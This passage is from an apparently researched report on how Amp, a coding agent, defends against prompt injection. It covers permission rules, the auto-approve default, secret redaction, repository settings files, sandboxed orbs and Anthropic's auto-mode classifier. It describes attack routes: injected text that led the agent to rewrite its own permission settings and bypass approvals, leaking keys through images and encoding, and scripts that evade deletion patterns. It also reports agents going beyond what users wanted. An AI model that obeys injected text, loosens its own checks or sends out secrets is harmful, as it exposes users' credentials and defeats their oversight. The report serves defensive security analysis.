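Sourcegraph issued no CVE number, and AWS issued none for Kiro either. The abstract of Rehberger's December talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs*, mentions "quiet patching" among the vendors' responses but does not name the companies that did it.

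Amp now pays researchers for reporting flaws through a bug bounty programme. It welcomes reports about prompt injection but usually doesn't pay for them, arguing that language models are inherently open to such attacks and that Amp is meant to run code. A report like Rehberger's on the settings file might therefore earn nothing now, even though the weakness was partly in Amp's own permission checks, which Sourcegraph could fix without changing the model.

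## What protects Amp's users from prompt injection now?

Most Amp users now depend on the models' resistance to injected text, a few filters and, if they use orbs, a separate machine. In August 2025 Amp gave users much finer control over what the agent could do without asking, but nine months later it turned off approval prompts for everyone who had not configured them.

### The permission rules of August 2025

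Amp's old allowlist covered only shell commands. On 7 August, Amp's *Tool-Level Permissions* introduced rules that can cover any tool and the inputs the model gives it. A rule can make Amp run the tool call, reject it, ask the user, or leave the decision to another program the user chooses.

Amp checks the rules from the top and applies the first one that matches. Suppose a user has these two:

1. Ask before any shell command that contains `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository.
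2. Allow all shell commands.

Amp would ask about `git commit -m 'WIP' && git push`, which matches the first rule, and would run `npm test` without asking. If the user swapped the rules, the one allowing everything would match every command and Amp would never ask. When none of the user's rules match, Amp applies its built-in rules, which allow harmless commands such as `ls`. According to Amp's *Permissions Reference*, users who want Amp to ask about everything else must add a catch-all rule at the end.

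On 25 August, Amp's *MCP Permissions* added similar rules for MCP servers. If no rule matches a server, Amp allows it. A company that wants to allow only approved servers therefore has to end its list with rules that reject all other local and remote servers.

Both sets of rules were released in the same month as Rehberger's posts about Amp. Neither announcement mentions the posts, and there is no other evidence that the posts prompted the rules.

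Amp's *How We Think About Permissions* warns that restrictions can fail because an agent that cannot read a file with one tool will look for another way, such as a shell command that prints the file. The essay distinguishes users who run several agents all day and tolerate some risk from those who want to review every step. For the first group, it suggests asking for approval only before commands that look like mass deletions and allowing everything else.

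### Why Amp stopped asking

Amp's May 2026 rebuild followed the first group's approach. Skipping every approval prompt had previously required the `--dangerously-allow-all` option, but it became the default for anyone who had not configured permissions. The old rules moved into a built-in plugin, which Amp loaded for users whose settings contained `amp.permissions` or a list of guarded files the agent could change, or set `amp.dangerouslyAllowAll` to false.

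Amp's reason was that checking a command's text no longer showed what it would do. Newer models chain commands together and write throwaway scripts. If a model writes five short Python scripts to do a job, searching its tool calls for `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, gives a false sense of security.

For example, one pattern in Amp's own suggested rule for mass deletions matches any command that contains "rm" followed somewhere by "rf". It catches `rm -rf build` but misses `python3 cleanup.py`, even if the script deletes the same folder, so an attacker could deliberately avoid it. The pattern would also interrupt `npm run format && npm run perf`, because "format" contains "rm" and "perf" contains "rf".

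The argument works well against lists of dangerous commands, but less well against lists of safe ones. A user could allow a few exact commands, such as `git status`, and have Amp ask before running anything else. Amp would then ask before running `cleanup.py` without having to work out what it does, but the user would have to check commands like this many times a day.

People seem to be bad at catching dangerous commands in permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

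The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to support its own replacement for approval prompts. Still, Amp probably gave up less protection than the change suggests, at least for users who had been approving almost everything.

Careful users lost more, and restoring the old behaviour now takes some work. Amp's *Tools*, from November 2026, warns that untrusted repositories, MCP servers and other outside material can influence what Amp does. It advises people who regularly work with such material to write a policy plugin or use an isolated environment. Administrators can distribute a plugin to a whole workspace. Amp keeps the old rule format for compatibility but recommends plugins, and its *Configuration* no longer lists `amp.permissions`.

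The new default probably also makes prompt injection easier to exploit. Embrace The Red's settings attack bypassed the approval prompt for shell commands. Without that prompt, a model that follows the injected text can run the attacker's program without changing the settings first. Sourcegraph's fix would then mainly help users who have turned permissions on. This is an inference from how the two versions work, not a published test result.

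### Newer models and filters

In its security reference, Amp describes its strategy as "defense in depth", meaning several layers that can each fail. It does not list approval prompts among those layers.

The first layer of protection is newer models, which providers train to resist injected instructions. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company paid by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With approvals turned off, as in Amp's default, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

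GPT-5.6 Sol became Amp's default model that month. The rates could differ in Amp, since the test used other agents and excluded the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. But the gap is large enough that the model a user chooses in Amp's selector probably affects security too. In November, Amp's "Staff Pick" was a Claude model, but Amp still listed GPT-5.6 among the models it used.

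Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, also thinks that newer models are much harder to attack. One of the posts describes a challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. Willison still would not use such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a better method might succeed.

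Amp searches the web and retrieves pages through an outside service, Parallel, which has its own defences against prompt injection. Amp does not explain how well they work. They cannot protect against injections in text that reaches the model another way, such as the code comment in the settings attack, an issue from an MCP server or a page the agent downloads with a shell command.

Secret redaction, which Amp announced on 30 May 2025, is meant to protect passwords and keys even if the model obeys an attacker. Amp replaces each secret it detects with a marker that shows only the type of secret, so the model and Amp's server never receive the real value.

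Yet two weeks later Rehberger reported the invisible-text and image flaws, which leaked an API key and the contents of a `.env` file. Nobody has publicly explained why redaction didn't prevent this, and Embrace The Red's account of the image attack does not mention redaction. Rehberger may have tested an older version, or the filter may have missed those secrets or not covered the tools that read them. The injected text did tell Amp to call its search tool in an odd way, but Rehberger did that to get around the model's refusals.

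Amp now detects keys from Anthropic and many other companies, along with common patterns such as password fields. It also makes "a best effort" to avoid reading `.env` files. Amp warns that redaction can miss unusual formats and encoded secrets, so an attacker could get around it by having the agent encode the key first. A script could also read a key and send it straight to the attacker without the key appearing in the conversation. Amp says redaction covers anything sent to an outside service, but it is hard to see how Amp could check what an arbitrary program transmits.

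Stored threads are useful mainly after an attack. A security team can search them for injected text and see what the agent did next. Enterprises can also connect their own scanning software to the threads.

The record is also a risk, because it contains parts of what the agent read. Amp stopped offering public threads in June 2026. Its post *The End of Public Threads* explains that newer models read so many files that it had become too hard to check a thread for sensitive material. The company described the change as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Amp also lists limits on data retention as a defence. These limits reduce what a later leak could expose, but deleting a thread also deletes any evidence of an attack it contains.

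Prompt injection usually earns no bug bounty from Amp, so outside researchers have little financial reason to test these layers. Amp pays cash for serious eligible flaws and gives Amp credits for minor ones. Researchers must show a real security impact and allow at least 90 days for a fix before publishing. Amp also runs yearly penetration tests, in which testers try to break into its systems, and shares the reports on request.

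### Files that come with a repository

An attacker can also put a settings file in a repository, and such files normally override the user's own Amp settings. Without a safeguard, opening someone else's project could start a harmful MCP server before the model had read anything. Wiz found a similar problem in Amazon Q Developer.

According to Amp's *MCP*, Amp requires the user's approval before it runs an MCP server listed in a repository's settings, but not before it runs one listed in the user's own settings. Rehberger's attack added its server to the user's own settings, so this check alone would not have stopped it.

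Amp also ignores seven settings when they come from a repository, because anyone able to change the repository could otherwise choose them for the user. They include `amp.dangerouslyAllowAll`, the rules for MCP servers and the proxy through which Amp connects to the internet. The older `amp.permissions` setting is not among the seven, so it is unclear whether a repository could loosen the rules of someone who still uses it.

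Plugins may give attackers another way in, because they are programs that Amp can load from the `.amp/plugins` folder inside a project. The May 2026 announcement of plugins does not mention an approval step, so checking that folder before starting Amp in an unfamiliar project would be sensible.

These safeguards apply to configuration, but they don't stop instructions injected through a comment in an ordinary source file, which the model still has to read to work on the code.

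### A model that checks the agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes another way to reduce approval prompts, in which a second model, called a classifier, decides in the user's place whether risky tool calls may run. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March, six weeks before Amp changed its default, and made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans in August.

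Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. The first scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. The second, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions. It receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so persuasive arguments and injected text can't easily influence it.

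Suppose a file tells the agent to send `.env` to a web address "for validation". The classifier receives the resulting tool call but not the file's instruction. It should block the call, because the call would send private data to a stranger and the user did not request it.

The classifier also addresses Amp's point about scripts. If the agent runs a script it wrote, the classifier evaluates what the script would do, not just the command that starts it. Another rule forbids the agent from changing its own permission settings, which was the central step in Rehberger's settings attack on Amp.

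In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

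Later results were better. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked auto mode, which missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models using auto mode. Anthropic ran or paid for all of these tests, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

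Claude Code's auto mode weakens Amp's case for its default. Amp was right that matching text cannot show whether a script is safe, but a program can have a model read the script instead. Claude Code's users get this check without doing anything. A team using Amp could build a similar one with plugins, which can ask a model yes-or-no questions, but would have to design and test it themselves.

### What an orb isolates

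Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode in August 2026. Willison agreed with him that unattended agents need a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can access.

Rehberger had given similar advice in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. heise online's *39C3* quotes his warning that "the model is not a trustworthy actor in your threat model". He told companies to assume that an attacker could take over an agent, and to put their security controls after the model's output. He also told them to run agents in isolated environments, preferably in the cloud, and to keep credentials for other systems off developers' machines. He advised turning off modes that approve every tool call automatically, but Amp made such a mode its default five months later.

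Orbs fit the rest of that advice much better. A harmful program running in an orb has no direct access to the user's laptop, personal files or other projects. This is probably Amp's strongest protection, because it does not depend on a model or filter recognising the attack. But Amp's command-line program still runs tools on the user's machine unless the user chooses an orb.

An attacker could still do damage inside the orb, which contains a copy of the project's code and any credentials the user has supplied for the task. A harmful program could send these over the internet if the orb's network settings allowed it. Companies that host orbs on their own infrastructure can apply their own security policies there.

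A harmful program could also remain after the task ends. Amp keeps a paused orb's files and memory until someone deletes the thread. To start new orbs faster, it also saves a snapshot of a prepared machine and reuses it for up to 72 hours. If the project's setup script had installed a malicious package, each orb made from that snapshot would contain it.

Amp's `amp sync` command copies an orb's changes to the user's computer, and its `--apply` option keeps them there. If injected text had made the agent hide a harmful command in the project's tests, that command would run on the user's computer the next time they ran the tests there. Users can review the changes in Amp before copying them.
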